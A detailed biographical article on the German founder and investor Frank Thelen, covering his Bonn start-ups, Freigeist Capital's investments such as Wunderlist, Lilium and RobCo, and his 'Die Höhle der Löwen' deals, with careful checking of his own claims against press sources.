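# Frank Thelen's career as founder, investor, television judge and author

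## The companies Thelen founded in Bonn, from twisd to Scanbot

Frank Thelen (born in Bonn in 1975) is a German founder and technology investor. Most Germans know him as an investor on "Die Höhle der Löwen", the German version of "Dragons' Den" and "Shark Tank", which the channel VOX has shown since 2014. He left the panel in 2020 and returned as a regular member in autumn 2025. He runs Freigeist Capital, his Bonn investment firm for early-stage start-ups. His press office, Frank Thelen Media, also presents him as founder of the fund company TEQ Capital and author of two bestsellers.

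Thelen began his working life by founding companies, and some of the terms needed to describe them recur throughout his career. *Start-ups in Germany* (Viete, 2025), a paper for the research department of the state bank KfW, defines a start-up as a young and innovative enterprise that aims to grow fast with new products, services or business models. Few start-ups can fund that growth from sales, and banks are reluctant to lend to them. Venture capital can provide the money instead. Investors put money into young companies in exchange for shares, hoping that a few will grow very large. If investors pay 1 million euros for new shares that make up a quarter of a company, the company is valued at 4 million, the founders' portion shrinks to three quarters, and nobody has to repay the million. Seed investment is the first outside money of this kind, which a start-up often takes before it has much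 revenue. Founders and investors usually see a return only at the exit, when they turn their shares into money through a sale or stock-market listing.

### Softer Solutions and twisd

Nearly all the information here on the 1990s comes from Thelen himself, through the CV on his website and his 2018 autobiography, "Startup-DNA". In *Hey 👋 it’s me, Frank*, he dates his first company, Softer Solutions, to 1994, when he was 18. The company offered a software framework for producing multimedia CD-ROMs, which combined text, pictures, sound and video. Thelen describes the framework as faster and more flexible than Macromedia Director, a popular tool for the same job. In 1996 Softer Solutions merged with another firm, Pro PC, and published CD-ROMs under the brand Create Media. The merged business also built and ran websites, including hallo.de and bilder.de, which Thelen counts among the first major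 ones in Germany.

In 1997, Thelen received 1.4 million DM (about 716,000 euros) in venture capital to develop and sell a router, a device that connects an office's computers to the internet. His company twisd AG called it LIC, for "LAN Internet Connect". It ran on Linux, a free operating system, with a core that twisd had heavily modified for security. Customers managed it through a web page, as most people do with home routers today, and Thelen says LIC was one of the first devices to work this way. He makes a similar claim for a twisd programming framework for web applications. Both claims rest on his word. An investor today would probably call the 1.4 million DM a seed investment, because it is the first outside money he mentions for any of his companies and he took it to create the product.

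By Thelen's account, twisd prepared to list its shares on the stock market in 1999, "but went bankrupt with the dot.com bubble burst". He gives no year for the bankruptcy, and his CV lists the whole period under 1994 to 2004. If the crash brought twisd down, the company went bankrupt in 2000 or later, because technology shares rose throughout 1999 and peaked in March 2000, both on the American Nasdaq and on the Neuer Markt, the Frankfurt stock exchange's segment for young growth companies.

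A listing would have brought twisd fresh cash and given its 1997 investors an exit. After the crash, hardly any young technology company could list, so twisd could count on neither.

Thelen describes the episode as a personal collapse as much as a business failure, and says he had personal debt at the time. Shareholders of an AG, a German stock corporation, are not personally liable for its debts, so the insolvency alone does not explain his. Founders who end up owing money have usually signed guarantees. The business weekly WirtschaftsWoche later turned long interviews with him into a book, which the bookseller Schweitzer Online advertises with the story of how he crashed after an insolvency and then found the courage to start new companies.

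### ip.labs

Thelen founded his next company, ip.labs, in 2004 in Bad Godesberg, a district of Bonn. It took no venture capital, and by his account it soon earned more cash than it spent and never needed outside investors. Its online photo service let people upload digital photos, arrange them into prints, greeting cards or a photo book, and order them.

Businesses that sold photo products paid ip.labs to license its software, which they put on their own websites. A 2024 company release on the press portal PresseBox describes the offer as "white label", meaning that the product carries the seller's name instead of the software maker's. Someone who ordered a photo book from a retail chain might have used ip.labs software without seeing the company's name. According to World of Print (2008), photo labs and photo chain stores all over the world, "especially in Europe", used the system.

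On 22 January 2008 the Japanese film and camera maker Fujifilm (2008) announced that it had bought all of ip.labs through its European subsidiary. It praised the software as easy to use and to adapt to each seller, and planned to combine it with its own photo printers. Fujifilm put worldwide revenue from online photo services at 940 million dollars for 2006 and annual growth at 20 to 30 per cent. By September Fujifilm (2008) was marketing its own "Internet Photo System".

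This was Thelen's first exit as a founder. Fujifilm did not disclose the price, and estimates run from 13 to 19 million euros. A newer version of Thelen's CV says that the management held all the shares when the company was sold. If so, the managers shared the whole price among themselves, and a founder would have earned more than from a sale at the same price in which outside investors took a share. It is not known how the managers divided the money. The company history of ip.labs lists only Thelen as founder, but the management's full ownership suggests that he had partners.

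Thelen also says that ip.labs was the world market leader. According to both his CV and the company's history, it reached that position, with more than 100 million users, five years after its founding in 2004. By 2009, however, ip.labs had belonged to Fujifilm for about a year. So even if the claim is true, it does not describe the company at the time Thelen sold it, though his CV entry for ip.labs runs until 2011 and he may still have had a part in what followed the sale.

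Evidence from 2008, when Fujifilm bought ip.labs, supports at most the claim that it was an important supplier with a strong position in Europe. Fujifilm had every reason to say it was buying a world leader, but it only called the systems "a prominent feature" in many photo labs and chain stores in Europe and elsewhere. The figure of 100 million users also needs care, since it presumably counts everyone who ordered through any shop that used the software. The Dead Pixels Society's *ip.Labs commemorates 20 years* (2024), from the photo trade press, describes the start-up as going quickly "from pioneer to world market leader", but this adds little because the phrase appears word for word in ip.labs's own anniversary release. The trade site was more careful about the company's current position, writing that it "says it is a leading" provider in its field where the release had "the leading".

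Fujifilm's announcement dates the work of ip.labs back to 1997, seven years before the company was founded. This may be a mistake, since the same text gives 1997 as the year Fujifilm started its own online photo business, or it may mean that ip.labs built on software from Thelen's earlier companies.

### doo

With doo, Thelen returned to venture capital and pursued a much larger plan, which was to collect all of a person's documents in one place and make paper filing unnecessary. Tech.eu's *Document app Doo goes the way of the dodo* (2014) reports that he founded the company in June 2011 with Marc Sieberger and Alex Koch. The three later founded Freigeist Capital together.

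The journalist Jürgen Vielmeier saw a test version of doo at the company's office in May 2012 and described it in Basic Thinking's *Hausbesuch bei Doo* (2012). When a user imported documents, the software analysed the text, identified each document's type, such as a till receipt, an invoice or terms and conditions, and added keywords. The user could then search by keyword, date or type, or click on a timeline to find documents from, for example, March 2006. To teach the software to tell invoices from receipts, part-time workers in the attic scanned many thousands of sample documents. The plan was for it to learn later from users' own documents, in anonymised form. Thelen now calls doo one of the first document management systems built around AI. It is hard to check whether doo was among the first, but the scanning work shows that machine learning was a real part of the product in 2012.

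Doo raised money quickly, reaching 6.8 million dollars by December 2011. The Next Web (2012) reported a total of 10 million in June 2012, after a Series A round, usually the first larger round after the seed stage. Tech.eu lists DuMont Venture, Target Partners and Lars Hinrichs, the founder of the business network XING, among the investors. Thelen's CV also lists e42, as Freigeist Capital was called until 2017, so some of the 10 million came from his own firm, though he does not say how much.

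Thelen had planned to release the Mac version of Doo's program in February 2012, but it was still not out in mid-May. He told Vielmeier that he thought of new functions every day and wanted to add them immediately, and that he would be satisfied only when his mother could use the program. He and Sieberger also insisted on native apps, programs written for each operating system, for the Mac, two versions of Windows, the iPhone and Android. Their rival Doctape from Hanover concentrated on a website and was already on the market. Doo by then employed more than 30 people and planned to have 80 by the end of the year. Vielmeier liked what he saw and predicted a nearly perfect product, but he advised the founders not to wait much longer.

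A public test version for the Mac followed in June 2012, an app for Windows 8 in October, and version 1.0 for the Mac in February 2013. The Next Web's *Access all your documents, wherever they are* (2013) described a free program that searched documents on the user's computer and in online stores such as Dropbox and Google Drive. Because the program was free, doo needed a very large number of regular users before it could start charging some of them, and it did not get them. At the end of October 2013 the company reported just over 200,000 users and 100 million processed documents. That average of nearly 500 documents per user does not show heavy use, because the software imported documents automatically and one large import could produce such a number. In its farewell post, doo admitted that downloads and activity had dropped sharply after the first installations and that the mobile apps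 had not changed this.

Doo switched off its servers on 17 March 2014, 21 months after the public test began. The Mac and Windows programs kept working on the user's own machine, but synchronisation and the Android app stopped. The company said, "Either our hypotheses were wrong or we didn't get the product right". Thelen's statements that spring were less consistent. In 9to5Mac's *Doo moves beyond document syncing, releases Scanbot for iPhone*, he denied that a lack of users was the reason. In Tech.eu's *German startup Doo rebuffed acquisition interest from Dropbox prior to product shutdown* (2014), he acknowledged that the user base, which he put at 300,000 with little engagement, had become too small to sustain the business. He was still convinced that consumers would take up such apps within a few years. The farewell post supports the second version. Doo closed despite winning prizes;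 Thelen's CV lists an "App of the Year" title from Apple and Microsoft's "Innovate 4 Society Award".

Before the shutdown, doo had talked to American cloud storage companies about its future. Several people told Tech.eu that these included Dropbox and its competitor Box. One person close to doo said Dropbox was ready to make an acqui-hire, a purchase mainly for the staff, as it had recently done with the Berlin company Readmill. Thelen declined to confirm Dropbox's interest but acknowledged talks with at least two large companies. He said he would rather build something new on doo's technology than move his team to Silicon Valley to "work as code monkeys". He was able to refuse because doo had enough money left to pay its core team of about 30 for at least another year, and he had earlier exits behind him.

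### Scanbot and its two sales

In April 2014 doo released Scanbot, an iPhone app that cost 99 US cents and scanned paper, which was one of the many things doo had done. According to The Next Web's *TNW's Apps of the Year* (2014), the user pointed the phone at a document and held still, and the app found the edges of the paper and took a sharp picture by itself. Scanbot could then save the page as a PDF and send it to the user's preferred cloud store, so doo no longer had to run one. Thelen told Tech.eu at the launch that Scanbot was just a little step and that the next product, due later that year, would have greater impact, but Scanbot became the company's business. His CV describes the switch to Scanbot as a forced move from a large platform vision to a single-purpose app that made money.

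Thelen handed the chief executive post to Christoph Wagner in 2016 to concentrate on investing. Meanwhile, the company found customers beyond the users of its app by selling other companies a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code to build into their own apps. An insurer could use it to let customers photograph a form, and a logistics company could use it to let drivers read barcodes.

Scanbot was sold in two separate deals, five years apart and for different assets, though biographies of Thelen sometimes treat them as a single sale. In 2020 the American company Maple Media bought the consumer apps, Scanbot and a smaller one called Unfade. The company that had made them, still called doo GmbH as it had been in 2011, kept the SDK and its business customers. It took the legal name Scanbot SDK GmbH only in August 2022, as Scanbot SDK (2022) announced. Because the company had sold products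 rather than shares, it received the money from Maple Media itself, and Thelen's side owned as much of the company after the deal as before.

Apryse (2025), an American maker of document software, announced in July 2025 that it had acquired Scanbot SDK, which Wagner still led. Apryse's law firm, Hengeler Mueller, said that Apryse had bought all the shares from the previous shareholders in Germany, which left Thelen with no stake. Neither published a price.

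Handelsblatt reported that Scanbot SDK sold for a price in the "almost three-digit" millions of euros, according to a summary by Thelen's press office, *Frank Thelen verkauft Start-up Scanbot SDK an Apryse* (2025). That would be roughly ten times the company's annual revenue, which the summary puts at just under 10 million. Two more press-office summaries repeat the price. *Vom Beinahe-Aus zum Millionen-Exit* (2025), based on an article in the magazine Business Punk, adds that Scanbot SDK was profitable and had nearly 100 employees and more than 300 business customers, including Deutsche Telekom and Axa. *Scanbot-Exit* (2025), based on a report by the start-up news site Gründerszene, uses the same "almost three-digit" wording as Handelsblatt, so the three reports may well share one source. Apryse's announcement confirms the sale independently of Thelen, but not the price.

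How much of the sale price Thelen received is less clear. According to the summary of the Handelsblatt report, Freigeist Capital was the main shareholder when Apryse bought the company. That could mean Freigeist held nearly all the shares or only the largest of several stakes, and doo had started out with several outside investors. Thelen had also founded Freigeist with partners, who would share in its earnings. Even if the price was close to 100 million euros, his own proceeds could have been much smaller.

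## Wunderlist, Lilium and the investments of Freigeist Capital

Freigeist Capital, the main shareholder of Scanbot SDK when Apryse bought it, began with money from Thelen's first exit. In *Wunderlist*, a June 2015 post on his website, Thelen says that he and Marc Sieberger put part of their earnings from the 2008 sale of ip.labs into "a small investment fund called e42". They wanted to offer seed money and their own experience to founders who cared about design and technology.

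### From e42 to Freigeist Capital

e42 started some time after the ip.labs sale in January 2008 and was investing by 2010, which makes it older than doo. Thelen and Sieberger had financed the makers of Wunderlist by the end of 2010, and Thelen dates his stakes in the shopping app kaufDA and the taxi app mytaxi to the same year. Directories and biographies give different starting dates for the firm. IncubatorList's *Freigeist* gives 2009 and Altss' *Freigeist* gives 2010. Some biographies have Thelen leading the firm only from 2014, which is too late given these investments. ONE's *Freigeist Capital* puts the launch in 2017, but the firm only changed its name that August.

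Thelen is the public face of the firm, but his partners do much of the daily work. According to his press office's summary of a WirtschaftsWoche portrait, *Die Männer hinter dem Start-up-Star* (2019), Alex Koch assesses the technology, from physics and materials science to software. Sieberger handles the business side, including the business model, sales channels and recruitment.

Freigeist usually invests between 500,000 and 3 million euros, according to Vestbee, a database for investors and start-ups. Altss reports that the firm makes one or two investments a year. It also reports that the partners help with product, technology, sales, operations, finance and hiring, and agree a 12-to-24-month plan with the founders to prepare the start-up for a Series A round. These profiles largely repeat what the firm writes about itself (Vestbee's switches to "we"), so they are better evidence of what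 Freigeist offers than of what founders receive.

Counts of its investments vary too. IncubatorList lists 25, with seven exits, while Teaserclub, another investor database, lists 35 transactions. ONE also lists 35, of which 32 were in Germany. A total of 35 is about two a year since 2010. Food is the largest category in ONE's count, with eight investments, probably because of television deals such as yfood and Ankerkraut.

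Each later funding round shrinks the percentages held by early investors and founders. Suppose a seed investor pays 500,000 euros for 10 per cent of a start-up, which then holds three more rounds, each giving new investors 20 per cent of the enlarged company. Existing shareholders keep four fifths of their percentage each time, so the seed investor's stake falls from 10 per cent to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12. If a buyer later pays 200 million euros for the company, that stake brings in 10.24 million, about 20 times the investment and enough to cover 19 equally large investments that failed completely. If the buyer pays only 10 million, the stake brings in 512,000 euros, and the investor has waited years to roughly break even. The investor may receive even less, because later investors often negotiate the right to recover their own money first.

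### Wunderlist

A few months after the ip.labs sale, Thelen and Sieberger met Christian Reber, who was running an agency in Berlin, at a local meetup. Some weeks later, Reber asked on the business network XING who wanted to help him build the next generation of project management software. Thelen had once written such a tool for his own company and disliked everything on the market, so he called Reber. Reber showed him designs for a web program with the working title Lunchbox. The basic version would be free, and users would pay for extra functions. Thelen and Sieberger decided to invest 100,000 euros through e42.

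Reber and five friends founded the company, 6Wunderkinder, in August 2010, according to a statement that December from High-Tech Gründerfonds (2010), a seed fund backed by the German government and large companies. Thelen was therefore an investor in Wunderlist, not a founder, though he calls himself "co-creator of the first product version" and says in his own post that he took part in product decisions.

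Wunderlist began as a by-product of Wunderkit, a large platform the team was planning. The team split off the to-do list to release something small quickly. Wunderlist came out in November 2010, and users downloaded it more than 180,000 times in seven weeks.

The claim that Thelen's firm, e42, was the first investor holds up well if it means that e42 took part in the first round. High-Tech Gründerfonds called its own 500,000 euros the company's "second investment" and mentioned an "Angel round" of 100,000 euros from private investors, which matches Thelen's figure exactly. The English text places the angel round after the fund's investment, which must be a mistake if the fund's investment was the second. The fund did not name the angels, and according to some accounts Thelen invested together with others. Only Thelen's post supports the stronger claim that e42 supplied the whole 100,000 euros.

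More investors followed in quick succession:

| Date | Investor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | e42 | €100,000 |
| December 2010 | High-Tech Gründerfonds | €500,000 |
| June 2011 | T-Venture (Deutsche Telekom) | €600,000 |
| November 2011 | Atomico | $4.2 million |
| 2012 | Earlybird | not published |
| November 2013 | Sequoia Capital, with Earlybird and Atomico | $19 million |

The T-Venture figure comes from Thelen. Eftimiu (2011), in *T-Venture invests in 6Wunderkinder*, reported the amount as undisclosed. Thelen also writes that 6Wunderkinder took only about 300,000 of the 500,000 euros from High-Tech Gründerfonds because it could soon get better terms elsewhere.

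Thelen arranged the deals with High-Tech Gründerfonds and T-Venture himself. Both had offices in Bonn, and a managing director of High-Tech Gründerfonds was a friend of his. Freigeist advertises this kind of practical help, and it came quickly. Looking back, Thelen thought he should have approached investors who had backed leading companies, but said he "also just hadn't the right network nor the experience back then". Reber found the larger investors and won over Sequoia in three days on a trip to the United States.

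The investors had paid for Wunderkit, but most of the first outside money went into Wunderlist. Thelen says he called Reber and proposed that they first build list synchronisation between devices, so that Wunderlist could move to phones. Wunderkit launched in February 2012 and failed within months. Thelen blames too many features and an unclear focus, and admits that he repeated the mistake with doo. High-Tech Gründerfonds sold its shares to Earlybird that May. Reber then gave up Wunderkit and had Wunderlist rebuilt from scratch. The new version attracted so many users in December 2012 that its synchronisation broke down. Reber replaced half of the responsible team over Christmas and hired Chad Fowler, an experienced American, to repair it.

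Microsoft bought 6Wunderkinder in June 2015, when Wunderlist had more than 13 million users. *Wunderlist App Creator Wants To Buy It Back from Microsoft* (Bekker, 2019) gives an estimated price of 100 to 200 million dollars. According to Thelen, the team still owned more than 30 per cent. He does not say what e42 held or earned. At the low end of that price range, each per cent of the company was worth 1 million dollars, or about 900,000 euros at the time. Even if later funding rounds had reduced e42's stake to one per cent, it would have received about nine times its first investment of 100,000 euros, unless other investors had a right to be paid first.

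Wunderlist's investors did well, but the app did not last. Thelen predicted in 2015 that it would last for a very long time, "and maybe even forever". Less than two years later, Microsoft announced that it would replace Wunderlist with Microsoft To Do, a new program by the same team. In September 2019, Reber publicly asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to let him buy Wunderlist back. Microsoft shut it down in May 2020 and plans to discontinue To Do as well in June 2027.

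### Lilium

Thelen's firm also backed Lilium, a far more expensive idea. Daniel Wiegand and three other engineers from the Technical University of Munich founded the company in 2015 to build an electric air taxi that takes off vertically, like a helicopter, and then flies on wings. Thelen dates his investment to the same year. Freigeist invested again in March 2020, in a $240 million round led by the Chinese internet company Tencent.

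Lilium's design used 36 small electric fans mounted in flaps on the wings. For take-off, the flaps pointed down and the fans lifted the aircraft. The flaps then turned slowly to the horizontal, and the fans pushed it forward. The company aimed for a speed of 300 km/h and a range of about 300 km.

Critics focused on the power Lilium's aircraft needed to hover. An aircraft can hover by pushing a lot of air down slowly or a little air down quickly, but the second method takes more energy. For the same weight, fans with a quarter of the total area need about twice the power. Lilium's fans covered a much smaller area than a helicopter's rotor, so the aircraft had to draw very high power from its batteries during take-off and landing. Cruising on its wings took much less power. Lilium bet that the aircraft would hover only briefly and save enough energy in cruise to make up for it.

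In January 2020 the aviation magazine Aerokurier questioned whether Lilium's aircraft could reach its performance goals. Four German aerospace academics supported the criticism and accused the company of using clever publicity to attract investors. Lilium replied that the critics had assumed its fans were only 20 per cent efficient while hovering, whereas 85 to 95 per cent was normal for comparable engines. At 20 per cent, the fans would drain the battery more than four times as fast as at 85 per cent.

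Thelen defended Lilium, saying in September 2021, a week after it went public, that he was more convinced than ever of its management and technology. As an early shareholder he had a financial interest in that view, though he also had access to the company that outside critics lacked. Forbes had by then published former employees' accounts of problems in flight testing. Test flights never settled the dispute. Lilium's five-seat prototypes flew without people on board, and the company became insolvent before it could fly the seven-seat version it meant to sell.

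Lilium went public by merging with Qell, a SPAC. A SPAC is a company with no business of its own that raises money from investors, lists its shares and then looks for a private company to merge with. The private company gets the cash and the listing without a normal flotation. Lilium's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 15 September 2021, with a valuation of about 2.4 billion dollars, including some 430 million euros of fresh money. It had no significant revenue and had lost 188 million euros in 2020.

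A listing lets early investors sell their shares, usually after a waiting period. It is unclear how many shares Freigeist sold, if any, so the listing may have been an exit for the firm or only a peak in the paper value of its stake.

Lilium ran out of money in 2024. WirtschaftsWoche put its accumulated losses at 1.36 billion euros in March. In July the Saudi airline group Saudia signed an agreement to buy 50 aircraft, but Lilium still had to finish and certify them before delivery. It asked the state bank KfW for a loan of 100 million euros, to be guaranteed half by the federal government and half by Bavaria. The budget committee of the German parliament refused the federal guarantee, and talks with Bavaria about 50 million euros also failed. On 24 October Lilium's board decided to file for insolvency for its German subsidiaries.

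Supporters of the guarantee pointed to about 1,000 jobs and to the public money that aircraft makers receive in other countries. Opponents did not want taxpayers to carry a risk that private investors would no longer take alone. Lilium's accounts partly support this objection. The company lost 263 million euros in 2023, and at that rate 100 million would have lasted less than five months, so the loan could have helped only by persuading private investors to add much more.

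Lilium stopped work on 20 December 2024 and dismissed its staff. Four days later an investor group called Mobile Uplift Corporation announced that it would buy parts of the company, and it later promised more than 200 million euros. The money never arrived, and Lilium filed for insolvency again on 21 February 2025. By April 2026 the prototypes had been scrapped because nobody would buy them. Creditors are paid before shareholders in an insolvency, so any shares that Freigeist still held were almost certainly worthless. The 2025 CV from Frank Thelen Media lists Lilium first among Thelen's start-ups and does not mention the insolvencies.

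### RobCo and the current portfolio

Freigeist's most valuable known holding may now be RobCo, a Munich robotics company. Roman Hölzl, Constantin Dresel and Paul Maroldt founded it in 2020 after meeting at the Technical University of Munich. Hölzl told Handelsblatt (2021) that many smaller manufacturers had avoided robots because they found them too expensive, inflexible and hard to control. RobCo therefore builds robots from modules that customers can recombine and reprogram for new tasks.

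Freigeist invested in the robot start-up RobCo in June 2021 as part of a 6.5 million euro round, according to *Frank Thelen joins robot start-up Robco* (Münster, 2021). Münster calls the round a Series B, but RobCo's Series B was a much larger round in 2024. *Robco secures 13 million euros* (Tischer, 2022) later reported that Freigeist had contributed a seven-figure sum. RobCo was one year old when Freigeist invested, so Thelen's *Newsroom* reasonably counts Freigeist among the company's first investors. RobCo also lists the firm among its backers.

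Sequoia, which had also financed Wunderlist, invested in RobCo in December 2022 as part of a 13-million-euro round. Christian Reber, by then a partner at Freigeist, also took part. Lightspeed Venture Partners led a Series B of 42.5 million dollars in February 2024, with Taylor Wessing (2024) as its adviser. It co-led a further round of 100 million dollars in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *RobCo nabs $100M to scale autonomous industrial robotics platform* (2026). Neither source lists Freigeist among the participants. If Freigeist did not invest in those rounds, its percentage stake shrank each time, as in the invented example.

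In October 2026 RobCo announced a valuation of 1 billion dollars, twice the figure at the start of the year, according to heise online's *Deutsches Robotik-Startup Robco wird zum Einhorn* (2026). The valuation was based on a share sale worth 40 million dollars, which also let employees sell some of their shares. Reuters's *German robot startup RobCo hits $1bn valuation, CEO moves to US* (2026) put the total raised at close to 200 million dollars. About 70 per cent of RobCo's business is in Europe, but Hölzl has moved to the United States, where the market is larger and growing faster. The company plans to launch Alfie, a two-armed robot that learns tasks by itself, in March 2027. Freigeist will realise its gain only when it sells its shares.

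Thelen also names Xentral and EnduroSat among his main investments. Xentral, in which he invested in 2018, makes software that smaller companies use to manage orders, stock and accounts. EnduroSat, a Bulgarian company, builds satellites for business customers and exploration missions. Teaserclub lists Freigeist's investment in EnduroSat under a Series A round in 2023.

Thelen's newest stakes are in consumer products. In autumn 2026 he wrote on LinkedIn that he had held a stake in Zahnheld, which sells electric toothbrushes and water flossers, since the beginning of the year. He describes the stake as his own, so it may not belong to Freigeist. His *Newsroom* also reports that he and fellow television investor Judith Williams completed a deal with the start-up Don Quiff on the terms they had agreed on the show.

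## Thelen's deals on "Die Höhle der Löwen"

Thelen met the founders of Don Quiff on "Die Höhle der Löwen", the programme that had made him famous. He sat on its panel from the first season in 2014 until 2020. During those years Freigeist Capital, which looked for technology companies, also invested in soup, spices, porridge and ice cream.

### From the pitch to the contract

Founders present their product in the studio and ask for money in exchange for a share of their company. The investors, called lions on the show, know almost nothing about them beforehand. Ralf Dümmel, who sat on the panel with Thelen, told Basic Thinking (2021) that he rang the head of production the day before his first shoot to ask for documents on the start-ups, and she only laughed. After the presentation, the lions ask questions and then drop out or make offers, alone or together. The founders can haggle, and the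 two sides shake hands to agree the deal.

The founders of Parce, a Munich maker of smart plugs, asked for 500,000 euros for 10 per cent, which valued their company at 5 million. The other four investors declined, Carsten Maschmeyer because he saw too much competition. Thelen talked of building a company worth 100 million euros. He agreed to invest 400,000 euros plus server capacity worth 100,000, but for 15 per cent, which cut the valuation to about 3.3 million. Munich Startup's *Disservice instead of a lion deal* reports that he withdrew after the show because he had become too concerned about the competition.

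He was free to do so because the handshake is not binding. According to *Yes Today, No Tomorrow* (Boerner, Frick and Fritz, 2025), the investor's team then carries out due diligence, examining the start-up's accounts, debts, contracts, patents and market before committing the money. Ordinary venture capital investors do much of this reading earlier. According to *"Die Höhle der Löwen" is damaging the start-up scene* (Henke, 2022), they usually have financial plans and market analyses before the pitch, take days or weeks to decide, and then send a term sheet, a written outline of the contract. On the show, investors and founders agree a price in under an hour.

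Many of these deals therefore fall through. Boerner and colleagues analysed 683 pitches from the show's first 13 seasons and found that 53.7 per cent ended in a handshake. The average deal was 193,000 euros for just over a quarter of the company, but 29.4 per cent of the handshake deals later fell through. That leaves about 260 completed investments, or 38 for every 100 pitches. Henke gives a lower cancellation rate of around 20 per cent, but Boerner and colleagues' figure is probably more accurate because they searched databases and news reports for the outcome of every deal.

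They also found that deals for larger sums failed more often. They suspect that founders exaggerate in the studio and that the checks reveal this, though they could not see who cancelled a deal or why. Some founders may want only the publicity. Freigeist's *DHDL Food Portfolio*, the firm's own account of its television investments, attributes failed deals to risks that Thelen did not know about during filming and to founders who changed their minds about the terms. Neither explanation fits Parce very well, since competition had already put Maschmeyer off in the studio.

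### Eleven completed deals

Freigeist lists 11 investments from Thelen's first seven seasons that went ahead:

| Season | Company | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meine Spielzeugkiste | toy rental | failed |
| 1 | Crispy Wallet | wallets | failed |
| 2 | Little Lunch | organic soup | sold to Allos, 2020 |
| 2 | Von Floerke | menswear | insolvent, 2019 |
| 3 | Ankerkraut | spices | majority sold to Nestlé, 2022 |
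| 3 | Lizza | low-carb pizza and pasta | majority sold to Cremer, 2020 |
| 4 | 3Bears | porridge | still in the portfolio when Freigeist wrote the list |
| 4 | Luicella's | ice cream | investment written off |
| 4 | Fittaste | ready meals | insolvent, 2019 |
| 4 | Pumperlgsund | egg-white products | insolvent, 2022 |
| 5 | yfood | drinkable meals | 49.95 per cent sold to Nestlé, 2023 |

Don Quiff brings the number of completed deals to at least 12. The list comes from Thelen's side, but it includes failures. Five of its 11 companies collapsed, and Freigeist returned its shares in Luicella's for a symbolic euro because a few ice cream shops in Hamburg, even successful ones, could not grow into the kind of company a venture investor needs.

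More than half of the investments therefore lost money, which is not unusual for venture capital. The companies did about as well as others on the show. *After the Handshake* (2026), a thesis at the University of Louvain on start-ups funded in the first 12 seasons, found that most were still independent or had found a buyer, although most of the survivors showed little sign of active business. Six of Thelen's 11 companies were still trading or had found a buyer when Freigeist drew up its list.

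The list omits handshake deals that failed, so it cannot show how often Thelen backed out compared with the other lions. According to the list, however, all his planned investments in seasons 6 and 7 fell through. At the show's average failure rate, even three handshake deals would all fail only about one time in forty. Thelen may have been unlucky, or he may have lost interest in the kind of company the show offered him.

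### yfood

Noel Bollmann and Benjamin Kremer had worked long hours in investment banking and found little to eat at night except chocolate and crisps. In 2017 they founded yfood in Munich to sell complete meals in a bottle. They appeared on the show in 2018, and Thelen invested 200,000 euros. Freigeist does not state what share he received.

Other investors soon put in far more. TechCrunch's *Nestle takes a big swig of Yfood* (2023) reports a total of 22.6 million dollars in outside money, 16 million of it from 2020. Thelen's 200,000 euros were about one per cent of that sum, but he had bought early, when shares were presumably much cheaper. Later rounds may have reduced his percentage stake.

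In spring 2023 Nestlé bought 49.95 per cent of yfood. The companies did not publish the price, but TechCrunch's sources valued yfood at 430 million euros and Nestlé's share at 215 million. According to documents seen by TechCrunch, all the venture investors were selling and the founders would keep the other 50.05 per cent. That left nothing for Freigeist, so Thelen had sold by the time the deal closed, on 31 March 2023 according to Houlihan Lokey, the investment bank that advised yfood. He probably sold in that deal, since Freigeist cites the deal's valuation as part of its own success, but TechCrunch does not name the firm among the sellers and he could have left earlier.

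At a valuation of 430 million euros, each per cent of yfood was worth 4.3 million euros, more than 20 times Thelen's first investment. His profit depends on how large a stake Freigeist still held and whether it had invested more after 2018, but neither Freigeist nor TechCrunch gives this information.

Nestlé agreed in June 2026 to buy the founders' remaining shares for a reported 220 million euros. *Nestlé buys out Yfood founders in first acquisition for new CEO* (Kinzelmann and Förster, Bloomberg) put the company's valuation at about 450 million euros, which fits that price. The transfer was due on 3 July, according to *Nestlé secures Yfood* (Heppel, 2026). Thelen had no shares left, but he had not missed much, because the company's valuation had risen by less than 5 per cent since his exit, even though annual revenue had grown from 120 million euros in 2022 to almost 150 million in 2025.

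*VOX-Video* (2026), a February notice from Thelen's press office, still calls yfood his "Goldstück", or treasure, and puts its revenue since the broadcast at more than 750 million euros. That figure is customer spending, not investors' earnings, and probably about half of it came after Thelen had sold his stake.

### Ankerkraut

Anne and Stefan Lemcke founded the spice company Ankerkraut in Hamburg in 2013 and presented it on the show in 2016. Mein-MMO's *Controversial corporation Nestlé buys Ankerkraut* puts Thelen's investment at 300,000 euros. Freigeist, citing Handelsblatt, puts Ankerkraut's revenue before its sale at 40 million euros.

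Nestlé became Ankerkraut's majority owner in April 2022. Gerhardt (2022) reported in *Nestlé buys spice start-up Ankerkraut* that the founders would keep some shares and the existing management would keep running the business. The date of Thelen's exit is clearer than that of his exit from yfood, because the trade magazine Just Food names Freigeist Capital among the investors who sold to Nestlé.

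The sale caused an outcry. Critics have accused Nestlé of profiting from child labour and buying palm oil from companies that destroyed rainforest, and many Ankerkraut fans did not want their money to go to Nestlé. Dozens of Twitch streamers stopped working with the brand. The Lemckes apologised to business partners, whom they had not been able to warn, and insisted that Ankerkraut would stay independent, according to W&V's *Ankerkraut-Gründer rufen nach Nestlé-Deal zur Mäßigung auf*. They also said they would not accept insults against their employees. Thelen congratulated them on Facebook, writing that they were now lions themselves and had won Nestlé as a partner.

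Thelen wanted to sell his stake, and a large food group is an obvious buyer for a growing spice brand. But the sale gained nothing for the fans, who had bought from a family business that worked to stay in close contact with them.

Three years later, in April 2025, Nestlé announced that it was transferring its shares back to the Lemckes. Neither side disclosed a price. Nestlé cited a "changed market situation" and its efforts to streamline its range of brands. Its statement does not mention the protests, so it is hard to tell whether they did lasting damage. Freigeist had already received its money in 2022.

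### Von Floerke

Thelen's deal with Von Floerke, a menswear start-up from his home city of Bonn, failed publicly. In 2015 its founder, David Schirrmacher, won over three of the show's investors, Thelen, Judith Williams and Vural Öger. Williams and Öger pulled out after a year (Brutkasten, *"Höhle der Löwen"-Startup Von Floerke schlittert in die Insolvenz*, 2019).

Schirrmacher sold his clothes online and through department stores such as Galeria Kaufhof, then expanded into caviar and spirits. German media reported that he had not agreed this change with Thelen. Thelen eventually left as well, and the two men argued about it in public. The company came under growing pressure and ran chaotic discount campaigns, while some customers reportedly waited months for their orders. In December 2018 it emerged that Bonn prosecutors were investigating suspected fraud and delayed filing for insolvency.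 Brutkasten reports no outcome of the investigation.

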